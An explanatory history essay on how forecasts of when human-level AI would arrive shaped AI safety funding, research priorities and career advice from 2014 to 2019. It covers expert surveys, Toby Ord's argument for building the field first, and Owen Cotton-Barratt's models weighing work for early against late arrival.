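# How beliefs about when AI would arrive shaped AI safety priorities and career advice, 2014 to 2019

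## AI safety work in 2014 and why the arrival date mattered to it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence doing what people want as it becomes more capable, and above all how to avoid a catastrophe if machines match or outdo humans at most intellectual work. The field was tiny in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI far more intelligent than its makers could drive humanity extinct while pursuing a badly specified goal. A small group of researchers, donors and career advisers took the argument seriously enough to act on it, and had to choose what to do first.

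Their choice depended on when human-level AI would arrive, which nobody knew. If it was ten years away, the few people already working on safety needed to produce usable results soon. If it was fifty years away, they could spend a decade or two recruiting and training others, and leave most of the research to people who would know what the dangerous systems looked like. The community came to call beliefs about this date "timelines", and its members usually stated them as probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by another.

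### The groups and what each could decide

Most of the people involved belonged to the effective altruism community or had ties to it. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible, so they often compare causes, charities and jobs by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do in each. They approached AI the same way, which is why so much of the debate reads like an argument about investment.

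Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, says FHI's turn to AI began with a book on extinction risks that Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its leaders could decide which questions to study and, once more money came in, whether to hire established researchers or train new ones. In 2018 they chose to train some new ones, through a two-year programme for young scholars and a set of doctoral scholarships.

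By the mid-2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, focused on mathematical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000 under another name. Its main decision was which line of research its small staff should pursue.

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and in 2015 its staff were still deciding whether to fund AI work at all. Their first assessment, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), put the yearly budgets of FHI and MIRI at about $1 million each. A funder of Open Philanthropy's size could change such a small field by itself. According to Sandberg, it granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018; the second grant was about nineteen times what FHI had spent in all of 2013. Much of that grant stayed unspent because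 the university's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring altogether.

80,000 Hours, named for roughly the number of hours in a working life, is a charity that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Its staff could influence whether several thousand ambitious graduates went on to a doctorate, an engineering job, a post in government, or a well-paid career with large donations, though the charity had no laboratory and no large grants to hand out.

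These organisations shared people as well as ideas. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was also a trustee of 80,000 Hours, according to the host of its podcast episode *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*. An argument that convinced a few people in Oxford, whether sound or mistaken, could therefore reach a funder and a career adviser quickly.

### Why the date changes the work

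Safety work in this period was broadly either direct research or field-building. Direct research is work on the safety problem itself. In 2015 GiveWell listed examples that its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, thought promising, including algorithms that learn human values instead of relying on programmers to write them down, and systems that keep working when conditions change. Field-building increases the number, skill or funding of the people who will later do direct research. At FHI, as Sandberg describes it, this meant persuading other specialists that a topic deserved study, showing that progress on it was possible, writing research agendas and setting up organisations.

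An extra person doing either kind of work achieves more when the problem is neglected, meaning that it receives little work or will have received little by the time people need a solution. Early researchers take the most promising questions, so each later one tends to add less. GiveWell found AI safety highly neglected in 2015, with very few people working on it full time and even fewer of them experts in machine learning. There were signs that this could change quickly. When Elon Musk gave $10 million that year for research on keeping AI beneficial, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that ran the programme, received about 300 applications for close to $100 million in total.

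The date AI arrives limits how many years the AI safety field has to grow. That affects how many researchers will have worked on the problem by then, and how much one person's work adds to theirs. The date also limits which efforts can produce results in time.

In an invented example, a mathematics graduate in January 2015 has two years to give to AI safety. She could do direct research, which would yield two researcher-years. Or she could run workshops and talk to students, and by January 2017 recruit one person who would otherwise have done something else. The recruit, a student, would need seven years to finish a degree, complete a doctorate and learn the subject.

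The recruit becomes useful in January 2024. If human-level AI arrives in January 2025, ten years after the graduate starts, the recruit contributes one year of work, and the graduate would have done better to do two years of research herself. If it arrives in January 2055, the recruit contributes 31 years, and recruiting is much better. The field may be crowded by the 2040s, and an extra year of work then may be worth much less than one in 2015. But a later year would have to be worth less than about a fifteenth of an early one before the graduate's own two years were worth more.

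The example's conclusion depends on how long the recruit takes to start work. If she is already a machine-learning researcher and needs one year to change topic, she starts in January 2018 and works for seven years before 2025, so recruiting is still the better choice even with AI ten years away. Early arrival favours direct research only over the kinds of field-building that take a long time to produce results. Much of the later disagreement about doctorates and engineering jobs was about this delay.

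Research done in 2015 might also miss its target, a worry GiveWell's staff took seriously. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that the most important work might be done by others later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant or inefficient. But they saw several reasons to start early anyway. Some risks might come sooner. A mature research community might need to exist years before advanced AI did, and building one could take a long time. Shaping the field early could have effects decades later even if AI was slow to arrive, and some of the research would help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only the first of these reasons depends on AI arriving early, and the second suits a late arrival because a slow-growing field needs the time.

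On the other side, the entry *Timing of existential risk mitigation* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's main discussion site, gives two reasons to work on near-term risks: people can aim their efforts better at dangers close to them, and only people alive now can act on those dangers, while others can handle the later ones. How much weight these reasons carry depends on the probability that AI arrives early, and the groups looked to surveys to estimate it.

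### What AI researchers expected

The survey that these groups cited most in 2014 and 2015 came from FHI. Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and published a short version of the results in 2014 and a fuller account in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist.

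Of the 549 people invited to take the survey, 170 answered. Their median dates for AI's arrival were 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2040 for a 50 percent chance. The 100 most-cited living authors in the field were arguably the group that best represented leading researchers. The 29 of them who replied gave medians of 2024 and 2050.

The ten-year gap at the 50 percent mark comes from who was in the sample. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from participants in conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. These included 72 from a pair of meetings on artificial general intelligence, attended by people who wanted to build or discuss human-level machines. People who thought the idea was confused had less reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused and called the questionnaire biased. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom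 pressed 28 non-respondents for answers, but only three replied, too few to settle the question. They said their aim was to gauge opinion and warned against treating the results as well-founded predictions.

Funders still used the figures, but cautiously. GiveWell cited the survey when it wrote that many researchers gave such machines a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Its staff added that they had not vetted these judgments, and concluded only that very powerful systems could exist relatively soon. A year later Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, using the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

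Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to every author they could contact from the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 replied (21 percent). This sample is probably much more representative of working researchers than the earlier one. The survey also used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

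Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45. They also asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That forecast gave a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122. The table shows these intervals as calendar years, counting from 2016.

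| Survey and question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all 170 responses: most professions | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2012–13, 29 most-cited authors: most professions | 2024 | 2050 |
| 2016, machine-learning authors: every task | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2016, machine-learning authors: every occupation | 2036 | 2138 |

The last two rows cannot both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 77 years later. The order of the questions is one plausible reason. People who got the occupations version first gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and may have had the hardest jobs in mind when they reached the general question.

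AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain medians, which show a further effect of wording. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability within a given number of years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the first gave a median of 40 years for a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, while the second gave a median chance of 30 percent within 40 years. The widest gap appeared when respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates and the question changed from tasks to occupations. For 20 years ahead, the median chance was 10 percent for machines doing every task and 0.01 percent for every occupation.

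Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's answer, so readers could not settle the question by trusting the most eminent researchers.

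The groups that used these forecasts also helped produce them. FHI researchers co-authored both surveys, Ord helped word the questions for the earlier one, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the later one. That does not make the numbers wrong, and the 2016 team took some care to limit bias, for instance by leaving the survey's subject out of the invitation. But there was little independent evidence to check the forecasts against.

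The surveys suggest that a sizeable share of experts would not rule out human-level AI within 20 years, though most thought it more likely to take longer. They do not establish whether the chance of arrival within 20 years was 10 percent, or several times higher or lower. Anyone with a grant, a research programme or a career to commit still had to decide whether to plan for early arrival (within 20 years) or late arrival (20 to 70 years away), and how to divide their effort between field-building and direct research.

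## Toby Ord's 2014 argument for building the field before doing the research

In July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord proposed that people worried about AI and similar dangers spend more of the next decade building up the field and working out where it should go, and leave most of the direct research to later decades. The essay covers existential risks in general, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and uses AI as its main example. It contains no formal model. Ord gives one reason to put work off and four reasons to start early, then considers which kinds of work each reason favours.

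### Why research done too soon loses value

Ord imagined someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another risk mattered more, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have been the better thing to work on. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have avoided the gamble by waiting until she knew more.

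Ord argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He called this nearsightedness. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the closer in time it is to the danger.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He didn't derive the figure, but moderate assumptions can produce it. He named four ways to lose value: working on the wrong risk, tackling the right risk in the wrong way, doing what others would have done anyway, and working without tools that people would later build. If each of these independently removed 44 percent of the value, the work would keep 0.56⁴ of it, or about a tenth. If the danger were only ten years away, researchers could see it better, and each loss might be 20 percent. The work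 would then keep about two fifths of its value. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that the case for waiting is much weaker when the date is closer.

### Work that gains from an early start

Ord's first reason to start early is course setting, which means checking whether a group is heading in the right direction and changing course if it isn't. If effective altruists were building up specialists in one risk when they needed people with more general skills, each year before they noticed would add to the waste. He counted his essay as course setting.

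Ord next considers self-improvement, a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. Someone who plans to get a university degree should do so early in her career, because she will have more years to use it. Organisations can improve themselves too, for instance by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth is work that increases the amount of work people can do later. In the simplest case, someone earns money and invests it at a real return of a few percent a year, so that it buys about twice as much labour two or three decades later. Ord expected far more from movement building, persuading others to give time or money to the cause, because some recruits will go on to recruit others. He wrote that an early hour of it "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour". He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely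 to fall apart.

He expected growth to level off once the movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest. In his example, an organisation goes from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1 million a year and then stays there. If it makes this change ten years before the money is needed, it raises $9.9 million more than it otherwise would, and if it does so thirty years before, it raises $29.7 million more. Starting early still helps, but the gain rises in proportion to the years left, which is much slower than compound growth.

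The last reason is serial depth. Some research may have to go through a long series of stages, just as a builder can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, however many workers are on site. That would be a reason to begin early even if many more researchers joined later. Ord was least sure of this reason. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

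Nearsightedness harms direct research most, because a result about one kind of AI system may be useless for another. Money, political influence and committed supporters can go to whichever risk turns out to matter. Ord concluded that people should build up these resources early and do more of the specialised work late, while leaving enough time for research that has to happen in sequence.

### The date behind the recommendation

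How long the early period lasts depends on when the danger arrives. Ord took his dates, 2040 and 2050, from the medians in the FHI survey. He inferred that most of the risk was about 25 to 35 years away, which he called a long time. He added that the best career advice might change over the coming decades, from helping with movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to doing specialist technical work. A charity like 80,000 Hours would then give graduates in 2034 quite different advice from graduates in 2014.

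The step from the survey to the plan is the weakest part of the essay. A median of 2040 means the respondents thought AI was as likely to come before that year as after it. A plan designed for a gap of 25 to 35 years could go badly wrong if AI came before 2040, and the original essay made no allowance for that. Ord also expected a long wait because much existential risk of all kinds might lie decades ahead, quite plausibly more of it in the 22nd century than in the 21st. That supports building general resources, but it's little help in deciding what to do about AI in particular.

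### How much growth the argument needs

If the work added by one hour of recruiting grows at a steady annual rate *g*, that hour becomes (1 + *g*)^*T* hours after *T* years. Reaching a hundred hours requires growth of about 20 percent a year over 25 years, or 14 percent over 35 years. The table shows the number of later hours for each hour of recruiting.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 35 years |
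|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 11 | 28 |
| 14% | 3.7 | 26 | 98 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 95 | 591 |

Ord expected double-digit growth, which could produce a hundredfold gain if it lasted until the dates he gave. He more cautiously estimated that using labour for growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value, and 10 percent annual growth for 25 years would be enough for that.

With ten years to go, growth of 20 percent a year yields only about six hours of research. That is still better than one hour, so a shorter horizon doesn't reverse the argument by itself. But if each recruit needs seven years of training before doing useful research, like the student in the earlier example, only recruiting done in the first 18 of 25 years counts, and the gain falls from 95 hours to about 27. With ten years to go, only the first three count, and the gain is 1.7 hours. When the invented losses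 from nearsightedness are included, recruiting beats immediate research by a factor of about 270 if AI is 25 years away and about four if it is ten years away. A factor of four is well within the error of the inputs. If AI is less than seven years away, recruits of this kind arrive too late to do any research.

A young movement can grow much faster than 20 percent a year. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalled launching Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in 2009 to help people donate to the world's poorest. He said more than 10,000 people had joined in the 17 years since. Going from two founders to 10,000 members in that time is growth of about 65 percent a year. He also said that AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, had grown in ten years from an idea that Allan Dafoe was trying to turn into a field to a profession with hundreds of practitioners.

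These are success stories, though, and joining a group of donors takes much less preparation than becoming a researcher. Some who joined would have come to the cause anyway. A movement's growth rate can therefore overstate what one more hour of recruiting adds.

### What early research is good for

Ord allowed for some research at the start. Specialists might need to find out whether a risk was credible and which parts of it deserved attention. Published work could win academic respect for the subject and attract many more researchers. It would also help raise money and keep supporters, since he thought a movement that stayed abstract for a long time would be extremely difficult to maintain. He valued this early research for its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth. Someone following his advice in 2014 might still have written papers, but would have had reason to choose one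 that leading machine-learning researchers would read over a more useful result that only a few insiders could follow.

Two days after the date on *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy argued that a movement needs something to gather around. Interesting research attracts people who want to do research, the commenter wrote, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The commenter added that trying concrete work teaches things that theorising can't, and that a movement may disband, or its members may lose interest, before the time comes to do the research.

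The table leaves out the risk of disbanding. If a movement that grows by 20 percent a year also has a 5 percent chance each year of collapsing, its expected growth is only 14 percent, since 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. Over 25 years, that cuts the expected gain from 95 hours to 26. The commenter's point about recruits also affects the growth rate, because if research attracts researchers, a community that puts off research to recruit may recruit fewer of them.

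### How Ord has changed the advice

Ord first changed his argument in a postscript, where he wrote that Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, had shown him "a major additional reason in favour of early object-level work". If a risk arrives sooner than people expect, few of them will have worked on it, so an extra hour of direct research is worth more. Some early research is therefore a hedge against early arrival, and Ord accepted that the effect could be large. Cotton-Barratt worked out the argument formally in 2015. Another commenter had made a similar point in July 2014, after asking whether 25 to 35 years was a long time. Someone objected in reply that people who start early only take the easy discoveries and leave the harder ones to others.

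Ord also came to expect AI sooner. In a Forum comment collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, he described a 2017 exercise in which FHI staff drew curves showing when they believed artificial general intelligence would arrive. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079. His was 2034, which was 17 years away. Growth of 20 percent a year over that time would produce a 22-fold increase.

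By 2026 Ord's median estimate was 2038, this time for transformative AI. He loosely defined this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In *Broad Timelines* he gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from then, and argued that people should plan for the whole range. For recruiting to produce a hundredfold gain by 2038, the field would have to grow by about 47 percent a year from 2026.

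Ord still thinks it is worth starting slow projects, such as building new fields, doing doctorates and training students. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. But he accepts that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that for direct research this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its value because AI could arrive first. That is a small loss if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

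Ord still makes the case for field-building but no longer thinks it should come first. In 2014 he wanted the community to build the field and then do the research, a plan that did too little for the cases in which AI comes early. Now he wants different people to do both at once, each according to their opportunities. He stresses slow projects because he thinks the community has shifted too far toward preparing for early AI. In a Forum thread, Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), he wrote that effective altruists' hedge against early AI had become "more of a full-on bet", and that they did too little for the half of cases in which AI comes later than their median date.

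One commenter on the Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* agreed that people should take the whole range of dates seriously but thought most of them should still focus on early arrival. The commenter argued that work for the near future is easier to target and usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. The commenter also saw a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and so expected far more slow projects to finish too late than Ord did.

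It is also still unclear whether the original advice was right for its own decade, because nobody can observe how the decade would have gone with more recruiting and less research. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Forum, reposted *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* with a poll on whether the community should have put more into growth over the previous ten years at the expense of research. One commenter who agreed thought that the community still had too little talent and power for the largest problems, and that other work had repeatedly drawn people and money away from projects that were good at recruiting.

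## Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model of work aimed at early arrival

In the FHI technical report *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) set out the full argument that led Ord to add his postscript. He claimed that people who want to reduce existential risk should, other things being equal, work sooner and favour the risks that might arrive early. His main reason, which Ord had accepted, was that few people will have worked on a danger that arrives early.

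Cotton-Barratt applied the claim to AI by comparing early arrival, within 20 years, with late arrival, 20 to 70 years away. He left out longer waits because current work would probably matter less. He put the dividing line at 20 years, where he thought the useful strategies diverged, and said readers could move it without changing the structure of the analysis.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord that field-building looked best if AI arrived late. Early arrival called for direct research, such as work on the value-loading problem, or how to give a machine the values people want it to have. Researchers preparing for early arrival might also have to guess what kind of AI would come, so that they could solve at least some cases in time. With more years, they could look for a more general solution.

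Suppose the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work if AI arrives early and 10,000 if it arrives late. Ten years of one person's work would then be 1 percent of all the work ever done on the early problem, but only 0.1 percent of the work on the late one. Cotton-Barratt added that another catastrophe or an unforeseen event might ruin long preparations before they became useful.

However, he wrote that almost everyone agreed late arrival was much more likely, and it also left time for recruiting to have an effect. He built two simple models to compare the size of these effects. One counts only the direct value of a piece of work, and the other counts only the further work it inspires.

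### Why an extra year of work is worth 1/r

One person's work is more valuable in a small field, and how much more depends on how fast returns diminish. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt imagined a problem that stays entirely unsolved until people have spent some amount of resources *D* on it, and is then completely solved. For questions such as how to build an economical fusion reactor, or how to write down a description of human values, nobody knows *D* even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, he counted a problem as this uncertain if the probability of *D* falling within any particular tenfold range was at most 30 percent.

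The simplest belief that passes the test treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, from a lowest plausible difficulty *x* to a highest *y*. The chance that *z* units of work will solve the problem is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

and one more unit adds the derivative of this, 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)). The logarithm in the second expression is a constant, so the value of an extra unit falls in proportion to the total. Each doubling of the total adds the same chance of success.

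For example, suppose making AI safe would take between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a 20 percent chance that the total falls in each of the five orders of magnitude in that range.

| Total work by the time AI arrives | Chance the problem is solved | Chance that one more researcher-year solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years | 20% | 1 in 1,150 |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 40% | 1 in 11,500 |
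| 10,000 researcher-years | 60% | 1 in 115,000 |

Whether people have the solution when they need it depends on the total work done by then. If others are going to do 10,000 researcher-years of work anyway, a volunteer's extra year makes a difference only if the problem's difficulty is just above 10,000. Her year adds the same amount to the final total whether she works at the beginning, when the field is tiny, or at the end, unless her early work is less relevant or changes what others do. Cotton-Barratt dealt with the first exception in his direct-value model and with the second in his growth model.

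### The direct-value model

The direct-value model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt used *S* ("soon") for the safety problem people face if AI arrives early and *L* ("later") for the one they face if it arrives late. For either problem *X*:

- *p*(*X*) is the probability that people will face problem *X*.
- *m*(*X*) is the probability that one extra unit of work on *X* will solve it.
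- *v*(*X*) is the expected value of that unit of work, which comes from its chance of averting a catastrophe.
- *r*(*X*) is the total work that *X* will have received by the time people need a solution, if *X* turns out to be the real problem. It counts less relevant work at a lower weight.
- *n*(*X*) is the relevance of a unit of work done now, compared with a unit done just before AI arrives. It measures the loss from nearsightedness.

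A unit of work helps only if people face the problem and the unit solves it, so *v*(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × *m*(*X*). The logarithmic rule makes *m*(*X*) proportional to *n*(*X*)/*r*(*X*). Dividing the value for *S* by the value for *L* gives

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

A result above 1 means a unit of work on the early problem is worth more than a unit on the late one. The first ratio is usually below 1, because most people think early arrival is less likely than late arrival. The second should be above 1 if people can see a near danger more clearly. The third should be well above 1, because the late problem will have had decades more work. The last ratio has *L* in the numerator, because a larger total makes each unit worth less.

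Cotton-Barratt left out a fourth ratio, for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. If the plausible difficulties cover six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, an extra unit of work is worth half as much on the first problem. He thought a factor of two was small compared with the other unknowns.

He also noted that *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) should strictly compare the average values of 1/*r*, because nobody knows the totals. The correction can be large. If the late field is equally likely to end up with 100 or 10,000 units of work, its average size is 5,050 units, but its average 1/*r* is the same as that of a field with about 198 units. Most of the value of preparing for late arrival then comes from the cases in which few others do so, and someone who uses a best guess for the late field's size will undervalue the work.

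### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt thought the assumption that work has no effect on other people's work was particularly questionable. In the growth model he went to the other extreme and assumed that all growth comes from work already done. Total work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, and raising it by 1 percent now keeps it 1 percent higher from then on.

Suppose the field has done 100 researcher-years of work so far and its total grows by 20 percent a year. One extra researcher-year now would add about 6 researcher-years to a total of 619 after a decade, and 237 to a total of about 23,700 after three decades. Both are increases of 1 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, a 1 percent increase always adds the same chance of success, about 1 in 1,160 with the difficulties assumed above, so the benefit of the extra year does not depend on when AI arrives.

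This changes how to interpret Ord's hundredfold gain from recruiting. At 20 percent annual growth, an hour of recruiting becomes 95 hours after 25 years, but if the rest of the field has also grown 95-fold, each of those hours is worth a ninety-fifth as much as it would be today. An hour of recruiting is still worth 95 times as much as an hour of research aimed at the same date, but its value no longer increases with the length of the wait.

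What remains is the size of the percentage boost, which depends on how much work people have already done. Writing *h*(*X*) for the work done on *X* up to now, one extra unit raises the total by 1/*h*(*X*), and so

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

Late arrival does better here than in the direct-value model because a contribution made today grows along with later work instead of being diluted by it. The early problem keeps an advantage only if people have neglected it so far. Cotton-Barratt said that his assumption of endless exponential growth favored late arrival and was probably unrealistic, since a real field would level off at some point. He also assumed that work on one problem never helps the other to grow, and wasn't sure which problem that favored.

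### The numbers from FHI

To get a rough sense of what the models implied, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at FHI to estimate each ratio. Eight discussed the odds of early versus late arrival before estimating them. For each of the other ratios, he collected five estimates made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*), odds of early arrival | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
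| *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*), relevance of work done now | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*), total work by arrival | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*), work done so far | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Direct-value model: *v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) | | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Growth model: *v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) | | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

With the median values, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work on the early problem is worth about three units on the late one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

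The last two rows also show the results of using the lowest estimate anybody gave for every input, or the highest. Under the direct-value model, the lowest estimates make late work eight times as valuable as early work, while the highest make early work 153 times as valuable as late work. Probably nobody held either set, and Cotton-Barratt didn't publish which answers came from the same person. He did say that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could turn a clear preference for early work into a clear preference for late work.

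The direct-value model's answer holds up across more of the estimates than the growth model's. If the odds stay at 0.22 and each of the five relevance estimates is paired with each of the five estimates of total work, early work comes out ahead in 19 of the 25 pairs. In the growth model, early work comes out ahead with only two of the five estimates of past work. The five guesses are still a poor sample, because they all came from people at one institute who had chosen to work on the subject.

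Which kind of work is more valuable depends on how likely early arrival is. In the direct-value model, with the other medians fixed, the two kinds are equally valuable when the odds of early against late arrival are 1 to 15, or a 6 percent chance of early arrival if AI comes within 70 years. In the growth model, they are equally valuable at odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The colleagues' median odds of 0.22, or 18 percent, fall between these, so the two models give different answers.

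Both models favour early work for a reader who puts the chance of early arrival above 25 percent, and late work for one who puts it below 6 percent. Ord's 2017 median of 2034, for instance, implies odds of at least one to one. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model would give 15 at those odds and the growth model 3. Cotton-Barratt used 1 percent as an example when he discussed how people feel about unlikely scenarios. At that probability his direct-value model would give 0.15, which clearly favours late work.

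He expected the truth to combine parts of both models and lie somewhere between them, but it may well lie nearer the growth model. Growth effects are large when they exist, because a contribution that grows with the field escapes the dilution that shrinks a direct one. To see this, suppose the early problem will end up with ten times the work it has had so far. Let work done now be 0.6 as relevant as work done just before an early arrival, and 0.4 as relevant in the late case, and keep the other median ratios. If a fraction *f* of the growth model's feedback is real and adds to the direct value, then

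*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = 0.22 × (0.6/10 + *f*) / (0.4/100 + *f*/3)

With no feedback this is 3.3, as before. It falls to 1 when *f* is only about 8 percent, and with half the feedback it is 0.72. So if work on AI safety attracts even a modest amount of further work, the median estimates slightly favor preparing for late arrival. If a field levels off long before a late arrival, less of the boost remains, and the balance shifts back toward preparing for early arrival.

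### What changes if returns diminish faster or slower

In the appendix, Cotton-Barratt warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work" and that a different rate could substantially change the conclusions, but he didn't calculate by how much. A simple way to estimate the effect is to let the value of an extra unit fall as 1/*r*^*a*, where *a* = 1 is the logarithmic case and a smaller *a* means returns diminish more slowly. The direct-value ratio becomes 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^*a*. In the growth model, a 1 percent boost to a large total adds more units than the same boost to a small one, so the ratio becomes 0.66 × 10^(*a* − 1).

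| How returns diminish | Effect of a tenfold larger total on the value of one more unit | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower: *a* = ½ (success rises with the square root of work) | falls to about a third | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic: *a* = 1 | falls to a tenth | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Faster: *a* = 1½ | falls to about a thirtieth | 10.4 | 2.1 |

With square-root returns, the direct-value model favours early work only slightly, and the growth model favours late work by nearly five to one. With faster returns, both models favour early work. The two models disagree in the logarithmic case, which Cotton-Barratt chose partly for simplicity.

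His own essays contain some reasons to consider the slower case. In one on the returns to whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt collected evidence for what he called a law of logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown by about the same amount each year while spending on research grew exponentially, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. But Cotton-Barratt also cited a study in which Roland Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic relation between first-rate contributors and total contributors only in mature fields, and a square-root relation in new ones. AI safety was a very new field in 2015. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

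The order in which researchers choose problems also affects the value of extra work. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt simulated a field with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, in which researchers worked on all the unsolved problems at once. When total resources doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, almost exactly as it would with square-root returns. Logarithmic returns would have halved it. He suspected that the model's fixed list of problems caused this result, since real fields usually find new questions as they grow. When he doubled the list to 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

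Another difficulty arises if part of the work has a known minimum size. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a task of unknown difficulty combined with a routine part that requires 1,000 units, so that a total below 1,000 has no chance of success. If the early field reached only 500 units and the late field 5,000, an extra unit of early work would be useless, even though the late field was ten times as crowded. If the early field reached 1,200 units and the late field 12,000, the extra unit would be worth about 55 times as much in the early case (11,000 divided by 200, the amounts above 1,000), well above the factor of ten in his formula. Whether AI safety has such a routine part, and how big it is, could therefore matter more than any of the ratios he asked his colleagues about.

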